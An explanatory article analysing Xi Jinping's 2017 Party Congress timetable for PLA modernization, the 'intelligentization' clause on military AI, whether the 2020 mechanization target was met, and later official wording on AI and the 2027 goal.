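# Xi Jinping's 2017 Party Congress targets for military modernization and "intelligentization"

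## What did Xi promise in October 2017?

The Communist Party commands China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), through the Central Military Commission. On 18 October 2017 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the commission, opened the Party's 19th National Congress with a report. In its section on the armed forces, he gave a timetable for modernizing the PLA, with goals for 2020, 2035 and the middle of the century. Two paragraphs later, he called for faster "intelligentization" (智能化), the official Chinese word for the military use of artificial intelligence. The timetable does not mention AI, and Xi gave no separate date for intelligentization.

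### The standing of a congress report

The Party holds a national congress every five years, where the general secretary's work report reviews the previous five years and sets policy for the next five in every field from the economy to foreign affairs. Miller's *How to Read Xi Jinping’s 19th Party Congress Political Report*, written some months before the congress, describes how the report is produced. A drafting group works on it for nearly a year. Party bodies down to the provincial level, government institutions and the PLA comment on early drafts and suggest several thousand revisions. The outgoing Central Committee, which acts for the Party between congresses, approves the final text the week before the congress opens. Miller expected Xi to influence the text strongly but warned against treating it as a personal speech, because it is a bargain among leaders, who agree on wording general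 enough for each constituency to find its own policy in it.

Congress reports use general language, but it is chosen carefully. Miller advises comparing each new report with the previous one for changes, even where a new phrase looks like filler. In 2012 Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, added a line about the Party's bad habits in writing documents and running meetings. Less than four weeks later the Politburo adopted an eight-point decision on those habits, and a Party-wide discipline campaign followed. In the introduction to its bilingual edition of Hu's report, *Firmly March on the Path of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a congress report arguably the most authoritative document in the Chinese system.

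### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

An artillery battalion can illustrate all of these terms. If the battalion still tows its howitzers behind trucks, mechanization (机械化) means giving it self-propelled guns, which can drive across country, fire, and leave before the enemy shoots back. For the PLA as a whole, mechanization means modern vehicles, ships, aircraft and other machinery.

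*China's "World-Class Military" Ambitions* (Fravel, 2020) describes informatization (信息化, usually "IT application" in official English) as the collection, processing and use of information in all aspects of fighting, so that equipment from different services works together in real time. For example, a data link lets a distant drone operator send coordinates straight to the guns' fire-control computers instead of having someone read them out over a radio.

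*China's 2027 Goal Marks the PLA's Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization* (Hart, Glaser and Funaiole, 2021) defines intelligentization as building AI and related technologies into military assets. For example, software could search drone video on its own, pick out what look like enemy launchers, rank them, and propose which gun should fire at each. An officer would then accept or reject the list.

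The software is useless without the video feed, and its proposals are little use if the guns take an hour to move. Each layer is also harder to check than the one before. An inspector could count the self-propelled guns and, with more difficulty, the working data links. It is much less clear what to count for the third layer, because officers could ignore the software even if every command vehicle had it.

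### The dated goals

The whole timetable is in the second paragraph of section X of the report. CSIS prints the Chinese and the official English side by side. The third column below gives a more literal translation, and the last row is the AI clause from later in the section.

| Date | Chinese | More literally | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 确保……基本实现机械化 | ensure that mechanization is basically achieved | "mechanization is basically achieved" |
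| 2020 | 信息化建设取得重大进展 | (ensure) major progress in informatization | "IT application has come a long way" |
| 2020 | 战略能力有大的提升 | (ensure) a big improvement in strategic capabilities | "strategic capabilities have seen a big improvement" |
| 2035 | 力争……基本实现国防和军队现代化 | strive to basically achieve the modernization of national defense and the armed forces | "the modernization of our national defense and our forces is basically completed" |
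| Mid-century | 全面建成世界一流军队 | (strive to) fully build a world-class military | "fully transformed into world-class forces" |
| None | 加快军事智能化发展 | speed up the development of military intelligentization | "speed up development of intelligent military" |

For 2020 Xi used the verb 确保, "ensure", but for 2035 and mid-century he used 力争, "strive" or "do all one can". He therefore committed to a result for 2020 but only to an effort for the later dates. Xinhua's *阔步迈向世界一流军队* (2017), a state news-agency piece from the week of the speech, keeps this distinction by quoting the "ensure" and "strive" clauses as separate sentences. The official English translation makes the distinction hard for an English reader to notice. It uses "see that" for 2020 and "make it our mission to see that" for 2035, which if anything makes the later goal sound firmer.

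The simplest explanation for "strive" is that Chinese leaders use it for goals a generation off and guarantee only those a few years off, so the word is weak evidence of doubt. In Xinhua's *China to boost full military IT application* (2012), Hu says that China "will strive" to basically complete mechanization by 2020. Five years later, with the date close, Xi changed the verb for the same goal to "ensure". Chinese planners used "ensure" again in 2021 for a new interim goal set for 2027, as Hart and colleagues note.

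"Basically" (基本) lets the leadership call a goal met while some of the work remains, and Xi attached no figure to it. The text gives no way to tell whether mechanization would be "basically achieved" if a tenth, or even a quarter, of the PLA's artillery battalions still towed their guns at the end of 2020. The people who set the goal therefore decide whether it has been met, and they declared this one met in November 2020. The other two parts of the 2020 step are even less precise. "Major progress" and "a big improvement" have no end point, and the report doesn't define "strategic capabilities".

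Xi also qualified the 2035 goal with "basically", but used 全面, "fully", for the mid-century goal. Fravel takes the contrast to mean that modernization would still need work after 2035, while noting that authoritative Chinese sources had published little on what the 2035 benchmark involves. Just before giving the date, Xi did list four things to modernize: military theory, organization, personnel and weaponry, so a PLA with excellent equipment but poorly trained officers would presumably fall short.

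Fravel reviewed the Chinese sources and found no official definition of "world-class". The 2019 defense white paper repeated the phrase without explaining it. In 2020 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, interpreted it as an ambition to become the preeminent global military power by 2049. Fravel disagrees, and the Chinese wording supports Fravel's reading, since 一流 means first-rate or among the best and does not imply a single winner. In his congress report, Xi also called for world-class universities, companies and manufacturing clusters. Writers in PLA journals, mostly expressing their own views, have proposed criteria for a world-class military. Xiao Tiefeng, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, lists near-real-time surveillance, the ability to move forces between continents, and realistic training, among many others. None of Xiao's criteria that Fravel quotes mentions AI.

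### The clause about AI

The AI clause is in a paragraph on combat readiness, two paragraphs after the timetable. The paragraph between them covers Party building, personnel and military reform. Xi opens the combat readiness paragraph by stating that "a military is built to fight". He then instructs the PLA to prepare for conflict in every strategic direction, develop new kinds of combat forces, train under realistic conditions and make more use of military strength. The nine-character AI clause, 加快军事智能化发展, comes next, followed by an instruction to get better at joint operations based on networked information systems.

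The official English, "speed up development of intelligent military", is so vague that a reader could miss the reference to AI. The Chinese term is more specific, but Xi's report doesn't define it. The paragraph gives no date and no measure, not even a soft one like "major progress". Without a starting speed, it is also hard to say what failing to "speed up" would look like.

Early state media coverage of the speech did not highlight AI. *CPC sets three timed goals for national defense*, a summary by the state broadcaster CGTN, lists the three deadlines and also highlights military management and military-civilian integration, but does not mention AI. In Xinhua's article, Wu Jieming, political commissar of the PLA's National Defense University, names five shifts of emphasis in military policy, including combat focus, innovation and efficiency, but not AI. Two months later, Xi spoke to an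 enlarged meeting of the Central Military Commission. In the extract published in English as *New Dimensions to Marxist Military Theory in Contemporary China* (2025), he repeats the 2035 and mid-century goals and calls innovation "the primary driver of development", again without mentioning AI.

This is fairly weak evidence about priorities, because summaries and extracts leave things out. A short new phrase in a congress report can also matter a good deal later, by Miller's way of reading. We can be confident only that in 2017 neither Xi nor the state media presented AI as a fourth item on the timetable.

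### Where the timetable came from

Xi was revising a twenty-year-old plan. On 7 December 1997 Jiang Zemin, then Party leader, told the Central Military Commission that the United States, Russia and Japan were working on military plans reaching beyond 2020 and that the PLA could not go on improvising. He proposed three steps, which appear in official translation in *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin, Volume II* (2012). The PLA would first lay a foundation by 2010, with fewer troops, better organization and a set of advanced weapons. Over the next decade, it would improve faster as military spending grew with the economy. China would then take another thirty years to "fully modernize" its defense and army by mid-century.

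Neither mechanization nor informatization appears in those steps. Fravel places the 2020 mechanization goal in Jiang's 1997 plan, but it is not in the published speech. Jiang did tell the commission that information technology was at the center of the changes in warfare. According to *江澤民時期軍文關係之研究*, a Taiwanese university thesis on civil-military relations under Jiang, by 2000 the leadership had added a "dual historic task" of completing both mechanization and informatization. The 2006 white paper, *China's National Defense in 2006* (China Daily, 2006), kept the three steps but rewrote the last one to say that by mid-century China would "basically reach" the goal of informatized armed forces able to win informatized wars. The next white paper, issued in January 2009, tied the 2020 date to basic mechanization and major progress in informatization. Hu repeated both goals at the 2012 congress.

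Xi inherited most of the 2020 goal from Hu. Hart and colleagues call the two men's goals the same, which is right for mechanization and informatization. Xi appears to have added the third part, strategic capabilities, which is not in Xinhua's account of Hu's goal.

The 2035 goal was new, but analysts disagree about how big a change it was. Some think Xi brought modernization forward by fifteen years, while others think he only added a checkpoint on the way to the old mid-century goal. The answer depends largely on which earlier text is used for comparison. The January 2009 white paper set a goal of "basically" achieving modernization by mid-century, and Xi applied the same phrase to 2035, which looks like an acceleration. Compared with Jiang's 1997 goal to "fully modernize", a basic modernization by 2035 looks more like a halfway mark.

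Fravel has a simpler explanation, which is that Xi picked 2035 to match the civilian plan. In the same report, Xi set that year for basically achieving "socialist modernization" in the country as a whole. The sentence setting the 2035 military goal supports this explanation because it begins "in step with our country's modernization process", and Xi used nearly the same phrase to the Central Military Commission that December. If Fravel is right, the date is weak evidence of when the PLA expected to be ready for anything in particular.

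"World-class" was also new to the timetable, though Xi had used the phrase with military audiences since early 2016. It replaced a mid-century goal that the 2006 white paper had expressed in terms of informatization. No earlier three-step plan had included anything like the AI clause. In 2012, Hu was still telling delegates that "full IT application" was the goal of military modernization.

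## Was the 2020 target met?

On 26 November 2020 China's defense ministry declared that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization. This was probably fair for the navy and the air force, but it was true of the ground forces, where old equipment was most common, only if "basically" is read generously. The PLA also made progress on informatization and strategic capabilities, and Xi had set no more specific target for either.

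### What Chinese officials said

Xi had made the same claim three years earlier. At a rally for the PLA's 90th anniversary on 1 August 2017, he said that the PLA had grown from a single-service force armed with "millet plus rifles" into one that had a full set of services and had basically completed mechanization, according to Xinhua's *Xi delivers important speech at rally marking PLA's 90th anniversary* (2017). In *The PLA at 90*, Blasko, Kania and Armitage (2017) quote the same line from the PLA's own newspaper and take it to mean that the PLA had reached its 2020 goal. The official English version of the speech, *Build Our Military into a World-Class Force* (Xi, 2025), omits the line, but it is only an extract, so the omission is little reason to doubt the two news reports.

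Xi told the 2017 Party Congress that the PLA would "ensure" basic mechanization by 2020. In July 2019, the Chinese government's defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, stated that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization" and urgently needed better informatization. It also repeated the 2020 goal, which was then seventeen months away.

The ministry made its declaration at the press conference where it also explained a new goal for 2027. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* reprints the Chinese sentence, 通过长期努力,我军已经基本实现机械化 ("through long-term efforts, our military has basically achieved mechanization"). The sentence gives no figure. Three weeks later, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi's thinking guides Chinese military toward modernization* (2020) that China had reached its "intermediate goal" for military development.

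Other Chinese sources that November were less flattering. On 8 November Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote that the PLA's mechanization and informatization were still insufficient. Cranny-Evans and Cociani (2020) reported for the defense publisher Janes that on 17 November state television showed an army exercise in Chongqing in which troops loaded Type 59D tanks onto requisitioned civilian trucks. The Type 59 is a Chinese-built version of the Soviet T-54.

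The 2019 and 2020 statements are fairly easy to reconcile. They are sixteen months apart, and even on the same day the ministry could have called the task basically achieved without contradicting the government's statement in the white paper that it was not complete.

Xi's August 2017 statement is harder to explain. If the PLA had already basically completed mechanization, it is odd that Xi made this a goal for 2020 two months later, and odder that the government still listed it as a goal in 2019. Most likely Xi was speaking loosely, comparing the PLA with the guerrilla army it grew out of, next to which almost any modern force looks mechanized. He may also have been reluctant to drop a goal inherited from Hu before its deadline. In either case, he used practically the same phrase for the PLA of 2017 and the PLA he wanted in 2020, so the phrase can't refer to a very precise level of equipment.

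### What the PLA had around 2020

A month after the white paper came out, Defense One's *China's Army May Miss Some of Its Modernization Goals* predicted that the ground forces might not be ready in time. The article notes that the PLA has never published definitions of mechanization or informatization, and it uses modern equipment as a proxy for mechanization. Its data come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute that counts the world's military equipment.

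By that count the army had about 5,800 main battle tanks, around 60% of them relatively modern in design and about 2,000 based on the Type 59. The infantry's vehicles were less modern. Only about 20 of the roughly 50 heavy and medium brigades, excluding amphibious ones, had the latest infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers into battle and support them with a cannon. Replacing the rest of the old equipment would have taken thousands of new vehicles and guns, so Defense One expected a "bare majority" of the army's armored vehicles, artillery and air defenses to be modern by 2020. It judged Xi's 2017 claim too optimistic and the white paper perhaps too pessimistic.

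The army had fallen behind partly because of government policy. *The Biggest Loser in Chinese Military Reforms* (Blasko, 2019), by a former US army attaché in Beijing, traces the policy to 2004, when the government officially put the navy, air force and missile force first. Li Zuocheng, then the army's commander, called its modernization "relatively backward" in 2016.

More recent figures from September 2020, two months before the declaration, are similar. Wuthnow (2020), in *Projecting Strength in a Time of Uncertainty*, told a US congressional commission that 40% of the army's tanks dated from the 1960s to the 1980s and that less than 4% were under ten years old. Just before the reforms that began in 2015, about half of the infantry brigades were only "motorized", meaning their soldiers rode in trucks. Wuthnow therefore suspects that the government was sincere when it wrote in 2019 that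 mechanization was unfinished.

The other services had old equipment too, but less of it. Wuthnow counts more than 600 J-7 and J-8 fighters in the air force, both based on 1960s technology. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2020) estimates that the air force and navy had about 2,000 combat aircraft combined, so these old fighters made up roughly 30% of them. The same report describes the navy as largely made up of modern multi-role ships, while Wuthnow notes that a large proportion of the surface fleet consisted of coastal patrol vessels from the late Cold War. Both descriptions can be right, because a count of ships gives a patrol boat the same weight as a destroyer.

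In a passage on 2021, the year after the deadline, the Pentagon judged that the army had finished its main reorganization but still needed significantly more new equipment to become fully modern (reprinted in IMR's *Major Ground Units of the PLA*). At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, the PLA showed two newer tanks, the Type 99B and the Type 100, which Xinmin Weekly (2025) describes as a new generation of armor. The parade is evidence that the PLA has some of these tanks, but not of what share of its brigades have received them.

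### How much is "basically"?

Xi did not say what percentage would count as "basically", so the table below uses three possible thresholds. It draws on the 2019 figures for tanks and brigades and the combined figures for aircraft. It counts every combat aircraft except the J-7 and J-8 as modern, which is generous.

| If "basically" means | Tanks: about 3,480 of 5,800 modern | Brigades: about 20 of 50 with the latest vehicles | Aircraft: at most 1,400 of 2,000 modern |
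|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | just met | missed by 10 | met |
| 80% | missed by 1,160 | missed by 20 | missed by 200 or more |
| 95% | missed by 2,030 | missed by 28 | missed by 500 or more |

With a threshold of 60%, the PLA met the target for tanks and aircraft but not for infantry vehicles, and with a threshold of 80% it missed the target for everything in the table. An ordinary reader would probably not call a job "basically" done at 60%, but the word can be read that way.

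The PLA could also have raised the modern share of its tanks from 60% to about 92% without buying any, by scrapping all 2,000 of those based on the Type 59. This wouldn't necessarily be cheating, since the leadership wanted a smaller army with better tanks, but it means that a percentage alone is a poor measure of how much modern equipment the PLA has.

The definition of "mechanized" matters at least as much as the percentage. Xinmin Weekly (2019) reported that all the missile and artillery systems in the October 2019 parade were self-propelled, and took this as a sign that mechanization was now general among the PLA's main weapons. By that standard, an old self-propelled gun counts the same as a new one. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, reads the goal as ground forces fully equipped with armored vehicles. That is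 stricter than Xi's wording, which included "basically" and did not single out the ground forces. But many of the 30 brigades that fail in the table presumably had older armored vehicles and would pass Wirth's test.

Xinhua's *China Aims to Complete Military Reform By 2020* (2016) gives a stricter version of the target, reporting that the military's five-year plan called for the PLA to finish mechanizing "all forces" by 2020. If that was the target, the PLA clearly missed it. However, Pekingnology attributes the "basically" wording to the same plan, so the translator may have dropped the word.

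The best defense of the ministry's claim is that it covers the PLA as a whole. The subject of the Chinese sentence is 我军, "our military", so a modern navy can make up for a backward army. The ministry came closest to defining a standard for the whole force a year later, in November 2021. According to the Global Times website, spokesperson Wu Qian told journalists that between 2016 and 2020 the PLA had retired its first-generation equipment, reduced the second generation, and "basically" built an arsenal with the third generation as its main body and the fourth as its backbone. If "main body" means a majority, any third-generation share above 50% would qualify. Wu gave no percentages and did not tie this description to the mechanization goal.

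The U.S. Department of Defense also left it unclear whether the PLA had met the target. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) referred to the PLA "generally achieving mechanization" as though this were established. A year later, the U.S. Department of Defense (2022) wrote that the PLA had "purportedly achieved" its 2020 goal. Yet around 40% of the army's tanks were still 20 to 40 years old, according to Geopolitical Monitor's summary of the 2021 report.

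The PLA missed several deadlines that outsiders could check, which is a reason for caution about the declaration. In 2015 the Central Military Commission published dates for individual parts of its reorganization, and Wuthnow found that the PLA was consistently late. It was supposed to cut 300,000 troops by the end of 2016, but officials did not declare the cut "basically achieved" until March 2018. Changes to the reserves, due in 2016, came in 2020. Wirth dates the end of the later phase of reorganization to 2023 and attributes the delay to the pandemic. Five weeks before the mechanization deadline, the PLA announced that it had met the target, which outsiders could not check. Wuthnow argues that Chinese leaders often keep goals ambiguous so that nobody can hold them accountable for failure. None of this shows that the ministry was wrong about mechanization, but its declaration alone is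 weak evidence.

### Informatization

For informatization, Xi promised only "major progress", which the Congressional Research Service's *China's Military* interprets as progress toward what Americans would call a networked force. The PLA certainly made some progress. Wu Qian said at the same 2021 press conference that a basic information network now covered the country's territory. According to Blasko, the PLA also used the reforms to give each of its five regional army headquarters a brigade to handle communications with subordinate units and the national headquarters. In 2026, Georgetown University researchers likewise saw significant progress on both mechanization and informatization.

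It is less clear whether the networks worked well in practice. A network can cover all of China without letting an artillery battalion receive targets from an air force drone. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's 2021 report, PLA writers were complaining in late 2020 that the services mostly worked together only at the strategic level, because commanders had trouble communicating with units from other services. Coordination often depended on a senior officer's authority to make people cooperate.

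Some of the PLA's problems had little to do with technology. It had only just issued a trial outline for joint operations, the first update to its operational rules since 1999. Wirth argued in 2025 that the PLA would not achieve fully integrated joint operations until a new generation of commanders, with experience in more than one service, had taken over and trained in large exercises. Xi's goal of "major progress" was a much lower standard. The PLA met it, and would have missed it only by making very little progress.

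### Strategic capabilities

The case for "a big improvement" is strongest for strategic capabilities. Xi later hinted at what he meant by the term. Grevatt reports in *President Xi calls for accelerated development of military technologies* that, at a conference on military equipment held after the 2016–2020 plan had ended, Xi credited "leapfrog development" in military technology with underpinning the country's strategic capabilities.

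Judged by its new long-range weapons, the PLA had made substantial progress by 2020. At the October 2019 parade it displayed the DF-41, an intercontinental missile with several nuclear warheads, and the DF-17, which carries a maneuvering hypersonic glider. In December 2019 Xi commissioned the navy's second aircraft carrier, the first built in China. The air force first used its new Y-20 heavy transport planes operationally in the 2020 pandemic response. The Pentagon counted about 350 Chinese warships and submarines at the start of 2020, compared with 293 for the United States, and more than 1,250 Chinese land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

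China's nuclear buildup was still at an early stage in 2020. In its report that year, the U.S. Department of Defense estimated China's stockpile at just over 200 warheads and expected it to at least double within a decade. A year later, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the department thought China might have up to 700 deliverable warheads by 2027. The new forecast implied much faster growth, but most of it would come after the 2020 deadline.

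*外界关注解放军2020* (Shi, Wu and Ma, 2020) quotes a more specific target that the air force had set itself. By 2020 it was to "basically" cross the threshold of a strategic air force, with third-generation aircraft as its main body and fourth-generation aircraft as its backbone. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese air force expert, told Shi, Wu and Ma that, judging by the 2019 parade, it had done so. The fourth generation in the Chinese numbering includes the J-20 stealth fighter, and a Taiwanese newspaper guessed that China might have 60 of those in 2020. That would be about 3% of the roughly 2,000 combat aircraft in the air force and navy, a rather small share for aircraft meant to be the backbone.

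## Does the timetable contain a deadline for AI?

In the main policy texts from 2017 to 2026, neither Xi nor the Chinese government set a date by which the PLA must reach any particular level of intelligentization. The closest thing to a deadline is 2027, because in November 2020 the defense ministry included faster work on AI in a new goal for that year. But the ministry did not say how far that work had to progress, so nobody will be able to show in 2027 that the PLA missed this part of the goal.

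### Official wording from 2020 to 2026

In the table, "integrated development" means pursuing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. None of the instructions came with a measure.

| When | Who and where | Instruction on AI | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Xi, to a Politburo study session | speed up integrated development | none |
| November 2020 | Defense ministry, explaining the 2027 goal | speed up integrated development | 2027, loosely |
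| October 2022 | Xi, report to the 20th Party Congress | continue integrated development; speed up unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities | none |
| March 2026 | Government, draft plan for 2026–2030 | speed up integrated development and unmanned intelligent forces; build an intelligentized military system | none |
| July 2026 | Xi, to a Politburo study session | gradually build an intelligentized military system | none |

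In 2020 the leadership added AI to its standard formula for developing the PLA. Pekingnology calls this a once-in-a-generation change, since the formula had last been extended some two decades earlier, to include informatization. That autumn the Party's Central Committee put the new formula into its proposal for the next five-year plan, along with a new goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary.

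Defense ministry spokesperson Ren Guoqiang then described four elements of the 2027 goal, according to Hart and colleagues: faster integrated development; faster modernization of doctrine, organization, personnel and weapons; quality and efficiency; and raising military and economic strength together. Ren therefore set a year for AI but no specific result to achieve by then. For example, the PLA would have sped up if it fitted targeting software to ten artillery battalions one year and twelve the next. In testimony, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, described the goal as accelerating integrated development "by 2027". That summarizes Ren fairly, but readers could easily mistake 2027 for the deadline to finish integrated development.

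At the 2022 congress, in *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, Xi (2022) said more about AI than the single clause he gave it in 2017. He told the PLA to study "informatized and intelligent warfare" and to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The reference to AI is again hard to spot in the official English version, which translates intelligentization as "the application of smart technologies". In the section on the armed forces, Xi also called for reaching world-class standards "more quickly", which sounds more urgent than the 2017 wording but is harder to check because he didn't repeat the mid-century date there.

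The current five-year plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, has no figures for military AI either. The Chinese government's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) sets numerical targets in other areas, including an irrigation efficiency coefficient of 0.6 and 22.4 billion cubic meters of standing timber. The part on the armed forces has no numerical targets for anything, so the omission is more evidence of military secrecy than of anything specific to AI. The draft's verb for the "intelligentized military system" is 构建 ("construct"), which does not imply completion, whereas Xi's verb for the world-class military in 2017 was 建成 ("finish building"). Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, reasonably reads the plan as giving priority to that shift, but giving it priority does not set a deadline.

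On 30 July 2026 Xi used almost the same phrase but added 逐步, "gradually". The official English in Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) keeps the word. This could mean that the leadership now expects intelligentization to take longer, but it is only one word, and in the same sentence Xi asked for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology. The PLA can buy drones quickly and still take many years to build a whole system around them. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi wants the 2027 centenary goal met 如期, "on schedule", but he mentions no schedule for AI.

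### Did the 2017 clause make AI a guiding principle?

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, has argued that Xi's 2017 clause made intelligentization a guiding principle of PLA modernization. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), published six weeks after the congress, explains why the PLA would take such an instruction seriously. The PLA expected AI to change the character of warfare, feared a "generational gap" between its forces and those of the United States, and was already funding a wide range of AI projects. On this view, the clause was meant to guide later decisions about research, budgets and training, and did not need a date.

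The other reading is that the clause gave only a general direction, with no target the PLA could meet or miss. An officer can cite it to justify buying drones with a simple autopilot or spending the same money on a research institute. The principle is also difficult to follow until its meaning is settled. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the US research organization CNA, analyzed 52 articles that Chinese official and military media published between the day of Xi's 2017 speech and 1 December 2020. Most of the writers did not explicitly define intelligent warfare, and they disagreed enough that Pollpeter and Kerrigan doubted the PLA had an official understanding of it.

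The two claims are largely compatible, because Kania's is about how much the clause mattered and the other is about whether anyone can test it. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, gave a formula consistent with both in the People's Daily on 26 November 2020. In Pekingnology's translation, development is to be "mechanization-based, informatization-led and intelligentization-directed", which makes AI the official direction of development. Xu also called integrated development a "major strategic thought and strategic requirement", which in official language is nearly equivalent to "guiding principle".

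However, Kania's reading fits 2020 better than 2017. In 2017 the clause was one instruction among several in a paragraph on combat readiness, and Xi did not add intelligentization to the general formula until nearly three years later. Kania anticipated the policy's direction, but the clause alone did not establish that direction.

### Leap ahead, or finish the earlier stages first?

Suppose an artillery battalion still tows its guns and receives its targets by radio. If the PLA modernized in stages, it would supply self-propelled guns, then data links, and finally targeting software. If it leapfrogged, it might give the battalion armed drones instead of new guns. Under integrated development, it could install the data links and software while the battalion waited for self-propelled guns.

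Kania wrote that the PLA was unlikely to follow "a linear trajectory" or the American path, and that it sought "leapfrog development" in technologies where the United States had no decisive lead and might never gain one. But she was mainly writing about overtaking the United States, which the PLA could do in AI without skipping any stage of its own modernization.

Xu's 2020 article is the most authoritative Chinese text on the question. He wanted the PLA to move from developing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization one after another to developing all three together, because other countries' intelligent military systems were already emerging. This meant working on AI before the earlier stages were finished, but not skipping them. Xu kept mechanization as the base, and he wanted the work on AI to produce "highly developed mechanization and higher levels of informatization."

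Five days later the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, gave a practical reason for working on all three at once. It said AI might help crews control increasingly complex machinery and help people sort the growing volume of data from networks. The newspaper also suggested upgrading some old equipment so that crews could operate it remotely alongside newer, crewed vehicles. If this works, old tanks will be more useful than equipment counts suggest. The PLA would still have to mechanize, because operating a Type 59 tank remotely does not improve its armor or gun.

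Some Chinese writers were more ambitious, arguing in several of the articles in the CNA study that AI could let the PLA catch up with or surpass the US military technologically. Wu Zhizhong, the Academy of Military Science researcher who called the PLA's mechanization insufficient in 2020, also wrote that its work on AI had "just started", but that the PLA was less far behind than in earlier, Western-led military revolutions. If he is right, the PLA has good reason to compete in AI even while many of its tanks are old.

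The CNA study is good evidence that these hopes existed, and weaker evidence of what the PLA planned to do. About three-quarters of the articles came from PLA-affiliated publishers, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that the articles may not represent official policy. None, including the optimistic ones, proposed using AI to make up for the "five incapables", the PLA's label for officers who cannot, for example, judge a situation or deploy their troops. The sample also ends just as the leadership adopted integrated development, so it can't show whether this settled the argument.

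Takagi (2022), in *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*, combines the two positions. Takagi, a Japanese fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, reads the three processes as parallel and infers that parts of the PLA were still not mechanized. He argues that the PLA might still catch up with the US military by intelligentizing only a small part of its forces. He compares this to Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which took 42 days although only a small part of the German army was mechanized and most of it relied on horses and foot soldiers.

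The analogy shows that an army can win before it is uniformly modern, but not that AI will help the PLA as much as tanks helped Germany. A year after its victory, much the same German army failed to defeat the Soviet Union, partly because its supplies could not keep up. A war over Taiwan would depend heavily on ships and supplies, so a small advanced force would help less. Takagi also warns that US restrictions on semiconductors could make the PLA's whole AI effort fail.

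In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (2024), Chai and Hsieh, two researchers at a Taiwanese defense institute, described AI as a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the gap with the United States, but did not expect it to reverse the American lead in military AI in the short term. They thought the PLA could meanwhile concentrate on particular kinds of combat or find new tactics for equipment it already has.

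Overall, the official texts support parallel development, and those from 2022 and 2026 do not return to development in stages. Some Chinese writers hope parallel development will let China leap past the United States, but this is a possible result of the policy rather than a description of it.

### Did 2027 replace 2035?

When the Party announced the 2027 goal, several outsiders concluded that it had brought the modernization deadline forward by eight years. Hart and colleagues collect examples. In November 2020, the Hindustan Times reported plans for a fully modern military "on par with the United States by 2027". In March 2021, Politico reported that China had accelerated its timeline. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who knows China well, wrote in Foreign Affairs that Beijing now intended to complete its military modernization by 2027.

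Hart and colleagues show that the 2035 goal remained in place after the Party added one for 2027. The five-year plan adopted in March 2021 contained both the 2027 goal and basic modernization by 2035. That month Xi told military delegates to the legislature that 2021 was the start of a new three-step arrangement. Senior Colonel Li Haitao of the PLA's National Defense University had already named the steps as 2027, 2035 and mid-century. The 2020 step was over, so a three-step plan needed a new first step. The belief that 2027 had replaced 2035 was understandable, because the Party had introduced a nearer date, told the PLA to "accelerate", and published little about what the goal required.

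Hart and colleagues also point to the propaganda value of the date. The anniversary falls on 1 August 2027, shortly before the next Party Congress, and gives Xi an occasion to celebrate his military record. This explains the choice of year fairly well, though the goal can still make real demands on the PLA.

Later texts strengthen the case that the modernization deadline was not moved up to 2027. In July 2026 Xi asked for "decisive progress" toward basic modernization during the 2026–2030 plan. Asking only for progress by 2030 would make little sense if the PLA had been due to complete its modernization in 2027. The best remaining evidence of acceleration is Xi's use of "more quickly" in 2022, but he was talking about becoming world-class, which in 2017 was the mid-century goal.

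The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published in December 2025, also lists separate goals for 2027, 2035 and 2049, and puts integrated development under 2027, as Ren did. It reports that the Central Military Commission set the 2027 goal internally in late 2019, about a year before China announced it publicly, and that China has not published significant parts of what the goal requires.

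### Taiwan and the 2027 goal

The Pentagon's summary for Congress goes further, stating that by the end of 2027 China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan. It bases this on three capabilities the PLA has linked to the goal. The first, "strategic decisive victory", likely means the ability to win a war with acceptable losses, probably over Taiwan and with the United States involved. The PLA would also need enough nuclear and other strategic forces to restrain Washington, and enough strength left over to keep other countries from joining in or taking advantage.

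The Pentagon uses "likely" and "probably" in the body of the report but omits them from the summary. Its reading is plausible but remains an interpretation of three short Chinese phrases. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the same report found that China's leaders were still unsure whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while countering possible US involvement. AI might help with all three capabilities, but none of the phrases mentions it.

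In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies assessed Chinese leaders' intentions and concluded that they had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. The agencies added that China publicly treats unification as necessary for "national rejuvenation" by 2049. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes their judgment that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as extremely difficult and very likely to go wrong.

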